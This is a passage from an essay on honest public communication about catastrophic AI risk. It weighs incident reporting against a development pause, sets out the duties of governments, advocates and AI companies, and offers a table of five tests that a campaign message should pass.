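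Experts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree about some policies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Incident reporting is easier to defend than a pause because it costs little, can be repealed, and produces evidence that would help settle the dispute. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 50% could both support it. A pause costs much more if the danger turns out to be small, so the case for it depends more on the disputed probability.

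### Who is paying

Governments spend public money and speak with official authority, so they have the strictest obligations. Two of the usual justifications for their health campaigns, preventing harm to other people and countering commercial marketing, could also apply to AI. But when legislators are still debating a bill, a government advertisement for it uses taxpayers' money to promote one side of the argument. Publishing test results and incident reports, or explaining a law already in force, is easier to justify.

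Advocates may take sides, and people expect them to. They should not present their own view as scientific consensus, and they should say who funds them.

AI companies know the most about their systems and have the most money at stake. An executive's warning may be an admission that hurts the company or a boast about how powerful its product is, and the public cannot easily tell which. Actions are more convincing than warnings. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Staff members who speak for themselves are in a different position from executives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which such staff signed, warns that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone and asks for tools that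 could slow the signatories' own employers.

### Tests for a campaign, and where they conflict

The literature on health and science communication suggests five tests that AI campaigners could apply before they publish anything.

| Test | A campaign that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Would an expert who disagrees accept the factual claims? | "Scientists agree that AI will probably kill us" |
| Does each estimate come with its source, time limit and conditions? | A poster that says only "70%" |
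| Would the message still work if people knew the campaign's aims and funders? | A worldwide halt promoted as child protection |
| Can frightened people do something that might help? | An extinction film with no bill to support |
| Does the campaign correct its mistakes in public? | A group that quietly deletes a failed forecast |

Any campaign can correct its mistakes, but the other tests sometimes conflict. The second test is hard to meet in a short advertisement. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer's approach would let a campaigner give up some precision, as in "many AI researchers think there is a real chance of catastrophe", while The Communication Initiative might call the same sentence spin. Putting the full range of estimates on a linked page helps, although few people will read it.

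A campaigner who is sincere about a risk can still mislead people about what experts believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95%. If he quoted only the median researcher's estimate of 5%, he would hide what he believes, but if he gave only his own, listeners might take it for the usual view among experts. He can avoid both problems by giving both numbers, though this makes a weaker slogan.

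A campaigner who believes that no currently proposed law would prevent extinction faces a worse conflict. Saying so frightens people and leaves them with nothing useful to do, but adding a petition she considers pointless deceives them. She could honestly ask people to support a law that would only buy time, as long as she said that was all it would do.

The tests also put campaigners who follow them at a disadvantage if their opponents ignore them. When a campaign admits that experts disagree, an opponent can quote the admission in an advertisement. The trials in which admitting uncertainty did not reduce support included no such opponent.
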